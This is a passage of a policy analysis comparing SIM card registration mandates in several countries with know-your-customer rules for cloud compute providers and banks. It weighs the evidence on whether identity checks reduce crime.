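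Poland reopened the question in 2025, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU. In a discussion paper described in Statewatch's *EU officials discuss banning anonymous use of mobile phones*, it complained that criminals buy cards in member states with looser laws. Poland used this fact to raise the idea of a common rule, while critics use it to argue that national mandates don't work. The Commission has not taken up the idea. After the Polish MEP Krzysztof Brejza warned that Russia was using SIM cards in hostile operations, the Commission said in September 2026 that the matter was up to member states, according to Eunews' *Ukraine and the Russian SIM-card issue* (2026).

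Mauritius repealed a SIM registration mandate, as Mexico had done in 2012. A 2018 inquiry into drug trafficking had recommended tighter control of SIM cards, and the resulting regulations took effect on October 31, 2023. Existing customers had until April 30, 2024 to register again or lose their lines, according to Mega.mu's *SIM card re-registration starts October 31 2023* (2023). Many people objected, especially to the biometric photographs, as Mauritius Times' *Upholding Civil Liberties* described. Shortly before the deadline, Chief Justice Rehana Mungly-Gulbul barred the state from deactivating the lines of people who had not complied, according to Expat.com's *Re-registration of SIM cards*.

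The telecom regulator announced the repeal on December 27, 2024, less than 14 months after the regulations took effect. The notice, ICTA's *Communique* (2024), is one sentence long and gives no reason. The dispute over biometric data is a likely explanation, but the repeal is not an official finding that registration had failed to reduce drug trafficking.

### The same argument about cloud computing

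Civil-liberties and industry groups used much the same argument in 2024 against the US proposal to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. They don't seem to have taken it from the debate about phones, since the comments from five of the groups discussed below (i2Coalition, CCIA, CDT, the Consumer Choice Center and ITIF) never cite SIM registration. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) comes closest, noting that a criminal could connect a cheap used computer or cellphone to open Wi-Fi and then replace the device. i2Coalition and ITIF instead develop a comparison with identity checks at banks, probably because the United States has such checks and has never required people to register a SIM card.

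Most of the groups thought attackers would get past the checks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2024) expected them to use stolen identities or take over other people's accounts. It also cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that hid its attacks behind routers and cameras it had broken into. A hacker who uses someone else's router never appears on a cloud company's customer list. ITIF added that attackers could hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that had already passed verification, much as people buy registered SIM cards on the black market.

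Honest customers, including Americans, would have had to prove who they were. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) said this could be intrusive. Foreign visitors can get a driver's license, so a license doesn't prove that someone is a US citizen or permanent resident. A provider that wanted documentary proof would have had to ask for something like a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate.

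The groups also disputed the cost. The Commerce Department had estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, and i2Coalition countered with a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 per review. Banks' reviews are probably a poor guide to the cost of checking someone who wants a small server. One member gave a more relevant estimate, that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program.

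The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) warned that thousands of providers would hold personal data that hackers could steal. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) expected governments to order providers to hand over the data. CCIA feared that other countries would copy the rule and use it against dissidents and journalists.

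CDT took a more moderate position. It supported the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American servers and did not ask the department to abandon identification. It wanted providers to keep less data for a shorter time, and to destroy copies of documents soon after confirming that a customer was a US person. Its main legal objection was to the reports on AI training. Under the Stored Communications Act, the government generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain customer records from a cloud provider, and the proposal would have required providers to send such records without one.

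#### Who has to show evidence

Like the critics of SIM registration, i2Coalition and ITIF said the government had to justify the rule and had not done so. They and CCIA relied heavily on a September 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the president. The committee concluded that identifying foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse of American infrastructure. But i2Coalition itself noted that the committee had received no rigorous studies of policies that try to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones. The committee's conclusion was an informed judgment by people from the affected industry, so it doesn't settle whether the rule would have worked.

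Industry groups preferred the proposal's exemption for providers with an approved program against abuse. In a joint letter, CCIA and other associations asked the government to put more emphasis on these programs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 executive order behind the identity rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST submits comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed regulation* described work on a consortium through which providers could qualify for the exemption. An abuse program can catch an attacker who uses a convincing false name, because it monitors what the account does. That monitoring also means it isn't clearly better for privacy than asking for a name.

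ITIF wanted the department to drop both the identity checks and the AI reports. If the department went ahead, ITIF asked it to collect baseline data and set criteria for a later review, including criteria for judging whether the rule deterred attackers or just led them to change their methods. In 2013, GSMA had recommended similar reviews for SIM registration.

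## The case for SIM registration

Interior ministries, police forces and telecom regulators are the main supporters of SIM registration, and some fraud researchers agree with them. Scam calls, threats and fraudulent payments often involve a phone number, and police can do little with a number they can't link to a person. A register gives them a name and makes it more expensive to collect the thousands of lines that a large fraud operation needs. Supporters admit that many registers contain many false names, but they blame governments that collected identities without checking them. Since 2025, several governments have responded by tightening their checks.

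### A first lead

When SIM registration became law in the Philippines in October 2022, the national police argued that it would help investigators. According to Cabalza's *PNP* (2022), a newspaper report on the force's views, the police cybercrime unit recorded 236 offenses involving SIM cards in 2020, 1,895 in 2021 and 4,254 in the first nine months of 2022. Michelle Sabino, the unit's spokesperson, said investigators had needed a court warrant to get a user's details, but warrants took time and judges sometimes refused them. Sabino expected the new law to help investigators identify suspects faster. Part of that gain would come from easier access to records rather than from better records, and privacy campaigners would see the easier access as a drawback.

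Supporters think a name helps even when it belongs to a nominee, someone who registers a line for another person to use. Police can find the nominee, ask who paid for the card, look for other lines under the same name, and bring charges. The Singapore Police Force's *18 Persons Arrested And Six To Be Charged* (2025) reports that police arrested 18 people in October 2025, during a nine-day operation, on suspicion of fraudulently registering SIM cards. Without a register, there would have been no one to arrest for this, but also no demand for nominees. The name is much less useful to police if the nominee sold the card for cash to a stranger.

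Police can also search a register by name to find a suspect's numbers, which they need before they can listen to any calls. In *Telecoms industry to tighten SIM card verification*, Malinga (2026) quoted the South African technology commentator Adrian Schofield arguing that court-ordered interception becomes pointless when police can't trace communications back to criminals.

### The cost of mass fraud

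One anonymous threat takes only one SIM card, but a fraud operation needs a steady supply because mobile operators look for unusual calling patterns and block the lines that show them. Fraudsters spread their calls and texts over many cards using a simbox, a device that holds a large number of them.

Eric Priezkalns, a former telecom risk manager who publishes the communications fraud news site Commsrisk, argued in *Indonesia Begins National Facial Recognition Trial for SIM Registration* that face checks and limits on the number of cards per person make SIM cards more expensive for crime syndicates. Because syndicates try to keep their costs down, he expects them to move to countries where cards are still easy to get. Thailand introduced live face checks in August 2025, and South Korea planned to make them mandatory in March 2026. Priezkalns predicts that if much of East Asia follows, more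 of the scam traffic reaching Western countries will start inside those countries.

This argument for deterrence is better than the usual one because scammers only have to find the cards too expensive; they don't have to fear arrest. One way to test it is to look at the prices sellers charge to verify fake online accounts with a phone number. But if Priezkalns is right, some of the fraud that one country avoids will move to another, and worldwide fraud will fall by less than the figures from strict countries suggest.

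### Mobile money and the comparison with banks

Philippine police counted 4,254 SIM-related offenses in 2022, of which 4,193 were scams involving electronic wallets such as GCash and Maya. Supporters of registration argue that anonymous phone numbers weaken the whole payment system. The police count doesn't measure how much of this fraud registration would have prevented.

Registration helps more directly against SIM-swap fraud, in which an impostor persuades an operator to move a victim's number to a new card and then receives the security codes sent to that number. An operator that checks the customer's face before replacing a card can stop this without help from the police. Indonesia's new rule covers replacement cards as well as new lines. However, a government could require the check for replacements, or for customers who had registered voluntarily, without making everyone register.

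Supporters also say that phone companies ask for no more than a bank does. Newsbytes.PH's *From SIMs to betting sites, PH platforms turn to ID-and-selfie checks* (2026) reported that the phone company Smart, the wallet provider Maya and licensed gambling sites now ask Filipinos for a government ID and a selfie taken live during sign-up. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, uses the banking term "know-your-customer" for the country's new SIM rule. The European Court of Human Rights upheld Germany's registration law in 2020. Phone companies do ask for similar documents, but people who don't want to identify themselves can give up online betting much more easily than a phone.

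### Blaming the checks

In September 2023, Philippine investigators showed a Senate committee that they had registered SIM cards using fake government IDs with a smiling monkey's face. Globe, one of the largest operators, told the committee that applications went directly into its system, so staff didn't see each one. A representative of Smart, a rival operator, mentioned technical glitches, according to *NBI test shows SIM registration system accepts IDs with animal faces* (2023). The investigators said the unreliable records were making suspects hard to track, according to GMA News' *SIMs may be registered with animal face, different names*.

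The monkey could be an argument for repealing the law or for enforcing it properly, and Senator Alan Peter Cayetano favored enforcement. In the Senate of the Philippines' *Cayetano wants stricter implementation of SIM registration law* (2023), Cayetano said there would be even more crooks without registration and that solving 99 percent of the problem would be good enough. Cayetano also proposed connecting registration to the national ID system.

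This reply has some force. Most registers were unverified until recently, so flat crime figures mainly show the effect of registers that anyone could join with a forged identity card. A register with reliable names might reduce crime.

The same reasoning would count against the 2024 American proposal on cloud customers, which let each provider choose which documents to accept. Supporters of strict SIM checks would expect this to produce another register with many false names, which critics could then cite as proof that identification doesn't work.

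### The tightening of 2025 and 2026

The new rules address several defects. In Indonesia, people registered lines with other people's details. Under the country's 2021 regulation, a buyer gave a national identity number and a family card number. The state news agency Antara reported in December 2025 that people often borrowed these numbers, or used them without consent, to run scams and illegal gambling. Hafid put losses from digital fraud between November 2024 and early 2026 at 9.1 trillion rupiah, or about $530 million, according to VOI's *Biometric Registration of SIM Cards Officially Valid*.

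Since July 1, 2026, Indonesians who want a new prepaid line have had to pass a live face check against the record for their identity number. Jakarta Globe's *New Indonesian SIM card rules mandate biometrics for locals, passports for foreigners* (2026) described the other parts of the regulation. Sellers must supply inactive cards, and nobody may hold more than three prepaid numbers with one operator. People can look up every number under their identity and ask the operator to block any they don't recognize. Users under 17 register with the identity and face of the head of the household, so the register names that person instead of the user.

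Indonesia's operators, unlike many elsewhere, support biometric SIM registration, though they want lower fees (Khalisha, 2026, *Industry backs biometric SIM card registration, seeks lower fees*).

South African operators recorded each customer's identity and proof of address, but criminals got false names into the register through forged documents, stolen identities, corrupt retailers and bulk registrations, according to Malinga. In June 2026 the operators' association said it had completed a framework agreement with the government to strengthen identity checks and more closely oversee everyone who sells or activates cards. The agreement is a stopgap while the government considers changing the law. Malinga expected better checks to make lines easier to trace but not to end abuse, particularly where criminals steal phones or identities.

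Japan's new SIM verification rule targets forged identity documents. From April 2027, operators will have to read the chip in a customer's identity document for most in-person sign-ups, according to Telecompaper's *Operators flag implementation challenges to Japan's new SIM verification rules*. A forger can imitate the print on a card much more easily than the data on its chip. Operators worry about the cost and whether customers will be ready.

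Papua New Guinea plans to link SIM cards to its digital identity, so shops would rely on a single official source instead of documents they can't easily check. Macdonald described the biometric check as token-based, which probably means the operator receives a confirmation rather than the customer's face or fingerprint data.

Philippine operators accepted around 17 kinds of government ID instead of relying on a single source. In November 2026, Smart became the first operator there to check customers against the national ID registry (Lopez, 2026, *Smart is first PH telco to use National ID verification*). The customer enters a name and takes a live selfie, and registration takes less than a minute instead of about three. The check is optional, so for now someone with a forged document can presumably still register the old way.

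Cyprus previously had no registration duty for prepaid lines, so its law was meant to address anonymity itself. Users had until November 10, 2025, to register, and operators were to disconnect unregistered lines the next day, including those in alarms and car-park barriers. According to the law firm Revera's *Urgent Compliance Notice*, operators must check identity documents but may not copy or store them. This leaves less for a thief to steal, but investigators can't go back and examine the document if a name turns out to be false.

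A new Indian rule gives messaging apps until December 31, 2026 to stop working on any device that doesn't contain the registered SIM, according to The Sentinel's *No SIM, No Service*. Without such a rule, a messaging account can keep working after the SIM used to open it is no longer in the device, and criminals have used this to run accounts over Wi-Fi on devices without a card. The government hopes the rule will curb cross-border scams, including "digital arrests", in which callers pretend to be police. Some honest users are already thinking of buying a spare SIM to keep their apps running.

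Other governments, including Nigeria's, are moving the same way, and Mexico began a new register in 2026.

### Testing the argument

Supporters of SIM registration in the Philippines have repeatedly asked for better verification. Soon after the monkey test, Senator Grace Poe, the law's author, acknowledged that scammers hadn't disappeared and asked for a live selfie, according to a Senate press release. In December 2023, Globe (2023) announced that its upgraded system could verify customers' data in as little as 24 hours. ABS-CBN's *Solons grill Globe after ID with cat photo used for SIM card* reports that in August 2024, investigators told a House committee they had just registered SIM cards with blank documents and a fake health insurance card showing a cat. Biometric Update's *Philippines telcos want direct access to national ID database for SIM registration* reports that by March 2025,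 Globe was asking for full access to that database.

In September 2026 the Philippine technology secretary, Henry Aguda, proposed cutting the number of documents accepted for SIM registration from 17 to three and said the national ID could make falsification impossible (*DICT mulls fewer valid IDs for SIM registration*, 2026). The police wanted to accept only the national ID and limit each person to five SIM cards (Xinhua, *Philippine police arrest 766 cybercrime suspects*, 2026).

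Each of these steps was a reasonable response to the previous failure. But supporters can always say that the last check was too weak, and if they do so every time, no result can count as evidence against registration.

The argument is testable only if it claims both that stricter checks put true names in the register and that true names reduce crime or help solve it. The first claim would be false if, after strict checks covered most lines, police kept finding that numbers linked to crimes were registered under the wrong names. The second would be false if the names became accurate but fraud fell no faster than in similar countries with weaker checks, and police solved no more cases.

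Nominees, who register SIM cards for other people to use, are the main threat to the first claim, because even a face check can't show who will use the line next week. Khalisha's *Biometric SIM registration hit 9.3 million as govt cracks down on misuse* (2026) reported that the ministry found retailers getting around the check within weeks of Indonesia's mandate. They were activating cards with their own details and then selling them, according to an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Biometric SIM Card Registration Misuse Causes Consumer Harm in Indonesia* (2026). The check correctly verified the retailers, but the register was wrong about who used the cards after they were sold.

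Supporters can answer that the three-number limit, if operators enforce it, forces a large seller to recruit many people. That is a good answer, but it relies on the limit rather than the face check. The Philippine police have also turned their attention to nominees, after arresting a 26-year-old accused of selling 400 pre-registered cards (Sigales, 2026, *PNP studying possible amendments to SIM Registration Law*).

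In October 2026, the Philippine regulator gave operators 15 days to check everyone with more than 100 numbers and cut off any lines those people could not show they still possessed, controlled and used legitimately. Romero (2026), in *NTC Orders Telcos to Purge Dubious SIMs in 15 Days*, noted that this could also disconnect honest people whose lines are registered in someone else's name, including lines tied to their bank or e-wallet accounts. Such a rule requires continuing supervision of phone lines, which is much more than checking a customer's identity at the point of sale.

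The official figures so far don't show whether requiring true names reduces crime. Philippine police counted 2,318 SIM-related cases in the month before full enforcement and 1,134 in a month afterward, according to Manila Bulletin's *PNP ACG alerts public to evolving scammer strategies exploiting SIM registration loopholes* (2023). That comparison covers only two months, and the monkey test suggests that the register was unreliable at the time. *Cybercrimes still up despite SIM registration law* (Cabalza, 2023) reports a 190 percent rise in the first half of 2023, but that was before full enforcement.

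In 2026 the police complained that almost all recent cybercrime cases still involved SIM cards, but that would probably be true under any rule, because nearly everyone who goes online has a phone. A more useful measure is the share of Filipino families who say they have been victims of cybercrime. It reached a record 8 percent in June 2026 while conventional crime declined, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Cybercrime victimization hits record 8% as lawmaker seeks easier reporting* (2026). The rise may partly reflect more people shopping and banking online.

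Supporters may also argue that registration helps investigators identify offenders. The commentary *When cybersecurity reminders are not enough* acknowledged that the law may have helped investigators, even though fraudulent texts still arrive daily. Philippine police arrested 766 cybercrime suspects and secured 81 convictions in the first seven months of 2026. To make their case, supporters would need to show how many of those cases began with a correct name from the register.

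Indonesia could run a better test. Nugraha (2026), in *Indonesia to Require Biometric Verification for SIM Card Registration*, reported that fraudulent registrations fell significantly during a six-month trial of face checks. But the checks were voluntary, so anyone with stolen ID numbers could still register the old way, and it is hard to see how the checks caused the fall. Nafian (2026), in *41,49 Juta Orang Sudah Registrasi Biometrik untuk Nomor HP*, reported that Indonesians had made 41.49 million biometric registrations by October 2026, more than twice the ministry's target for the year but only about 14 percent of active lines.

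The ministry could therefore compare how often face-checked and older lines appear in fraud complaints. Because scammers use up cards quickly, the fairest comparison would count complaints over the same period after activation for lines activated before July 2026 and lines activated after. If the face-checked lines appeared just as often, better verification would have failed as a remedy for fraud. The ministry has not yet required existing customers to register again, and Antara News' *Biometric SIM registration is voluntary for existing users* (2026) reported that the ministry would evaluate the policy before deciding whether to do so.

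## The case that phone registration is a poor guide to compute rules

Both sides of the SIM registration debate offer lessons for people writing rules for cloud companies, but only if phones and computing power are alike in the ways that matter, and there is a good argument that they aren't. Indonesia's SIM rule has to work for close to 300 million active lines, whereas a rule about computing power can require checks on just a few companies that each spend millions of dollars.

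Many failures of SIM registration come from its scale. A shop clerk has a few minutes to check a stranger's documents and may never see that customer again. A provider renting out thousands of AI chips negotiates a contract first, which gives it time to read company records and question directors. It also wants to know whether the customer can pay, and it can stop the service at any time. People without identity papers don't rent thousands of chips, so a rule with a high threshold would not exclude them. A large company also has a weaker claim to anonymity than someone making a phone call.

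This argument applies only to rules that cover few customers. The 2024 US proposal would have covered a student renting one small server, so experience with SIM registration remains relevant to it. Providers can check a small number of large customers more thoroughly, but those that want to evade the checks will be more capable. A fraudster may pay a stranger to register a SIM card, while a company that can afford thousands of chips can pay lawyers to set up subsidiaries in several countries.

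### Egan and Heim's proposal

The most detailed plan for a narrow scheme came out in October 2023, before the US government proposed its own rule. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) recommended that the United States require providers to identify customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced AI models.

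Proponents of identifying compute customers thought it was feasible because only a few companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, could supply enough computing power to train a leading model. These companies charge by the chip-hour, so they already know how much each customer uses. Few customers could afford to train such a model, since GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million. Developers also usually need thousands of chips in one connected cluster, which they have to reserve in advance through a sales team.

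Renting out chips also gives a government more control than selling them. Once a chip has left the country, the seller can't take it back or see what it does, but a provider can end a customer's access immediately. For this reason Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers. They preferred to require a license only for customers on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations under export restrictions, and only for large amounts of computing power.

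#### A threshold that moves

Egan and Heim would have counted the total number of operations a customer's chips perform. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out the calculation:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds of use × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which can each perform up to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and runs them at 40 percent of that speed. In 90 days they perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵, which would take this customer about 19 months. The November 2026 US rule counts capacity instead of accumulated use, so a customer with a Chinese parent company would exceed the rule's limit with these chips on the first day.

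The proposed starting threshold was the amount of computing power used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. Providers would track each customer's running total and send warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the identity checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because leading models need many times more computing power than ordinary projects.

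The government would review the threshold regularly with industry. Better training methods might justify lowering it, since they would let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. If society became better at managing the risks, the government could raise it.

The case for treating compute differently from phones depends heavily on this threshold. Egan and Heim wrote that the computing power used in training was doubling every six to 12 months. At that rate it would grow 8- to 64-fold in three years, and a threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would cover many more companies. Raising the threshold would keep the number of customers small, but more efficient training would let developers build dangerous models below it. A government may eventually have to choose between missing some of those models and checking many more customers.

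#### What providers would do

Compute providers would collect far more information than a phone shop does, including a company's proof of incorporation, tax number and lists of directors and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, they would record dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. They would check these details against official registries, ask in general terms how the customer would use the computing power, and look into anyone the customer planned to sublet it to.

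The compute provider would then keep monitoring the account. A company might say it needed chips to run a finished model but order a cluster better suited to training a new one. The provider could notice this from the number of chips and how they are connected, without reading the customer's code or data.

The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would have to report customers who matched them. Possible warning signs included being on a sanctions list, unclear funding, board members with ties to a country of concern, and large data transfers to such a country. Another was requesting much more computing power than current leading models need. Any honest company training the next leading model would do the same, so this sign seems more useful for warning the government about advances in AI than for finding criminals. Providers would also keep records of the large requests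 they approved or refused.

#### Government capacity and foreign partners

Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme. It would need outside experts, because providers would know much more about the technology than their regulators. The government could order a provider to cut off a customer, fine providers that broke the rules and pay employees who reported violations. It could also spot-check customers, which is realistic for a few dozen companies but not for millions of phone users.

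The insistence on fines came from banking. Between 1972 and 1985, American regulators didn't enforce a law requiring banks to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply, although customers also became more evasive.

If the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy might move to providers in countries with looser rules. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the United States to negotiate similar rules with other countries, starting with those that host many data centers. They estimated that Europe had about a quarter of the world's data centers. They also proposed an intergovernmental body to share information and set standards. The United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused, but Egan and Heim expected cooperation to work better.

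#### Limits they conceded

The scheme would miss dangerous models that need little computing power, including some that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. It also dealt mainly with training and left open how to oversee companies that use a lot of computing power to run finished models. Providers can't easily verify what customers say about their work, and some sell "confidential computing" services designed to keep even the provider from seeing the data.

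Like the November 2026 rule, the scheme could miss a customer who split a large project among several providers. Providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, but US antitrust law may limit what competitors can share. To address this, Egan and Heim suggested official guidance or new legislation, along with methods that let companies find matching names without revealing their full lists.

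This problem remains unsolved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the approach is weak against customers who split their use among providers, and notes that providers' records don't cover computers a company owns. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a system in which providers would report each customer's total use twice a year to BIS or to approved auditors. If BIS received all the reports, it could add up a customer's totals, provided the customer used the same name with every provider or BIS could link the names.

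### What the United States has adopted

The 2024 US proposal had no size threshold for identity checks. Egan and Heim had suggested light checks for everyone and full checks only for the largest users.

The November 2026 rule is closer to Egan and Heim's plan, but it applies only to customers with ties to certain countries. Egan and Heim also wanted to use customer checks to enforce future safety rules on American AI developers, and they raised the possibility of covering technology companies' in-house computing. No US rule on compute customers does either.

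A follow-up by Heim and other researchers, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), gave providers a larger role. It describes how a provider could check whether an AI system had a required license, refuse to run it if it didn't, and shut down a system that behaved like a computer worm.

The November rule relies on BIS's power over chips, so Congress has considered giving the agency direct authority over cloud access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, and the bill went to a Senate committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). In June, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) argued that stopping Chinese access to American chips through the cloud would require providers to run KYC checks. The Senate version covers only basic infrastructure services. A company could avoid it by training a model on a platform that the provider manages, as the think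 tank IAPS pointed out in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*.

### Why Egan and Heim look to banks

Egan and Heim draw on banking because it has the most mature KYC system, and they never mention SIM registration. Banking also fits their problem better than SIM registration does. When a company opens a bank account or rents thousands of chips, its owners may matter more than the employee who signs the form. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adopts the same comparison, calling KYC for computing power "a natural extension of its success in finance."

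Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between SIM registration and identity rules for compute customers, so the comparison here is original reasoning, with no specialist debate to test it against.

#### How a bank checks a customer

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 set up in 1989, writes the international standards. As *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) explains, these standards require banks to verify a client's identity, identify its beneficial owners and understand the purpose of the relationship.

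When a furniture importer applies for an account at an American bank, the bank takes the company's name, address and identification number and checks them against documents or official records. It then has to identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company and a person who controls it. If nominees hold the shares, the bank has to find the real owner at this step.

Next, the bank assesses risk by asking where the importer's money comes from and how much the importer expects to pass through the account. If an owner comes from a country with weak controls, for example, the bank may ask more questions and supervise the account more closely.

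After the account opens, the bank monitors it. If an importer that expected to handle $50,000 a month starts receiving millions from unrelated companies, staff investigate. When they can't find a good explanation, they send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Banks also report cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not they look suspicious.

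Most SIM registration laws require nothing further after the identity check. A bank can still catch a customer who passed its identity check by using a nominee, because the account's activity may not fit the business it supposedly belongs to. Egan and Heim's scheme would give compute providers similar chances to catch such customers later.

### What bank checks achieve

Investigators do use the reports. For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, and more than 72 percent said they had used bank reports in investigations. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) reported that more than 87 percent of the investigations the tax agency's criminal unit recommended for prosecution over two years had a related filing from a bank or other financial business.

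The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, found a much smaller role at the start of cases. Suspicious activity reports prompted 11.7 percent of the tax agency's investigations, and cash reports 9.2 percent. The figures are compatible because bank records seem to help investigators mostly with people they already suspect, which is still useful for attribution. But even when a case has a related filing, investigators may not have needed it to solve the case.

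US financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports and 20.5 million cash reports in fiscal year 2024. Law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4 percent of the roughly 167 million cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023, or about nine million, through FinCEN's system, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). A compute scheme with a few dozen customers wouldn't produce this many reports, though one with a low threshold might.

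The best evidence on crime comes from *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025). The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) evaluates countries' anti-money-laundering controls on a schedule set years in advance, and countries improve those controls mainly during the evaluation period. The paper matches each country under evaluation with five similar countries that were not, and compares them over the next four years. Detected money laundering cases rose by 31 percent in the evaluated countries, but there was no measurable change in fraud, corruption, drug trafficking or human trafficking.

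Crime may still have fallen. As Fracassi and colleagues note, the crime data are poor, four years may be too short, and better detection can hide a fall in offenses. Criminals may also have moved to countries with weaker controls. The evaluations cover a country's whole system, including police work and confiscation, so the study can't isolate the effect of identity checks.

Estimates of the share of criminal money that governments intercept range from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. According to the abstract of *Anti-money laundering* (2020), anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and compliance costs are more than a hundred times the money recovered, though the data are poorly validated.

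*AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a post on the finance blog Moneyness, responds to such figures by arguing that anti-money-laundering rules also work by forcing criminals into expensive detours. Supporters of SIM registration make the same argument about the price of cards. The argument is plausible in both cases, but a low interception rate can't confirm or refute it.

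#### What the checks cost

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products. GAO found that verifying customers' identities accounted for 29 percent of compliance costs, and reporting for 28 percent, at 11 banks it studied.

The costs extend beyond banks. Fracassi and colleagues estimate that a country's cross-border trade fell by 3.7 percent in the four years after an evaluation. Foreign direct investment rose by 8.1 percent, perhaps because investors prefer countries with cleaner financial systems. Trade fell less when a country's rules became more like those of its trading partners. This gives some support to Egan and Heim's call for international alignment, although trade in goods is only a rough guide to the market for cloud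 services.

Egan and Heim expected a compute scheme to cost much less because so few customers would face full checks. Their reasoning is sound, but it weakens their use of banking as a precedent. Banks check almost everyone who opens an account, so if the number of customers makes SIM registration a poor guide, it makes ordinary banking a poor guide too. The closest parallel is how banks treat large corporate customers, and none of these studies reports results for that group separately.

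#### How the rules have grown

A narrow rule may broaden over time. Judge and Kashyap (2024) describe the history of American anti-money-laundering policy as "a largely one-way ratchet," with both its aims and its scope growing. In a recent example, FinCEN proposed in November 2026 to confirm that banks may ask business owners about their immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

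The more aims a policy has, the harder it is to tell whether it works. Ferwerda (2018) asked European officials about the goal of anti-money-laundering policy and got answers ranging from confiscating criminals' assets to complying with FATF's own recommendations. Egan and Heim's scheme is meant to enforce export controls, warn of advances in AI and help with future safety rules, and it could succeed at one of these while failing at another.

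### Finding the owner after August 2026

Egan and Heim worried about shell companies and hoped a new federal register of company owners would help. Starting in January 2024, a 2021 law required tens of millions of companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. Court orders interrupted the reporting, and in March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the requirement against American companies.

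On August 11, 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners and said it would delete the information Americans had already reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the requirement "burdensome" for law-abiding business owners and said ending it would not compromise national security, according to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. A foreigner who sets up a new company in Delaware does not have to report, because the law treats the company as domestic.

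The register was not open to the public, so a cloud provider could not have looked up its customers. But the government could have compared a provider's information about a corporate customer with what that customer had told FinCEN, and it can no longer do this for companies formed in the United States. The change matters less for a Singapore company that rents chips in Malaysia, since the American register would not normally have covered it.

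Banks must still identify the owners of their business customers, but since February 2026 they no longer have to do so every time an existing customer opens another account (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026). They must check again if they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier information or if the customer's risk requires it. FinCEN's November proposal would make this change permanent.

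Egan and Heim expected compute providers to get ownership details easily, because customers would already have prepared them for their banks. That is probably still true of honest customers. But a company that wants to hide its parent can give the cloud provider the same false ownership details it gave its bank, and if the company was formed in the United States, there is no longer a federal register to check them against.

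## Whether registration has reduced crime

Researchers have compared crime across countries to study banks' identity checks on customers, but both sides of the debate over SIM registration rely mostly on police statistics, anecdotes and GSMA's statement that no empirical evidence shows registration reducing crime. That statement appears to be correct, but hardly anyone has tried to measure the effect, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that registration has no effect.

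### What GSMA's claim rests on

In its 2013 paper, GSMA said it knew of no empirical evidence that mandates reduce crime, or that a lack of registration is associated with a greater risk of crime or terrorism. It cited two works in support, neither of which is a study of crime rates. Jentzsch, in *Implications of Mandatory Registration of Mobile Phone Users in Africa*, used data on 32 sub-Saharan countries from 2000 to 2010 and found that registration slowed the growth of phone use. The estimate comes from a fixed-effects model, which accounts for lasting differences between countries. The other work, a 2006 survey of the rules in 24 mostly rich countries, found that nine required registration.

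GSMA also drew on the British and European reviews described earlier and on an assessment from Mexico. These judgments by officials and experts deserve some weight, but none included an estimate of how much crime there would have been without a register.

GSMA therefore bases its claim on a lack of studies, which is different from a study that found no effect. Suppose a good study estimated that registration had cut extortion by 2 percent, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points either way. That would rule out a fall of more than 5 percent, and a government could reasonably conclude that the policy did little. With a margin of 30 points, extortion could have fallen by almost a third or risen by more than a quarter, so the government couldn't tell whether the policy had worked. For SIM registration, there isn't even an imprecise estimate like this.

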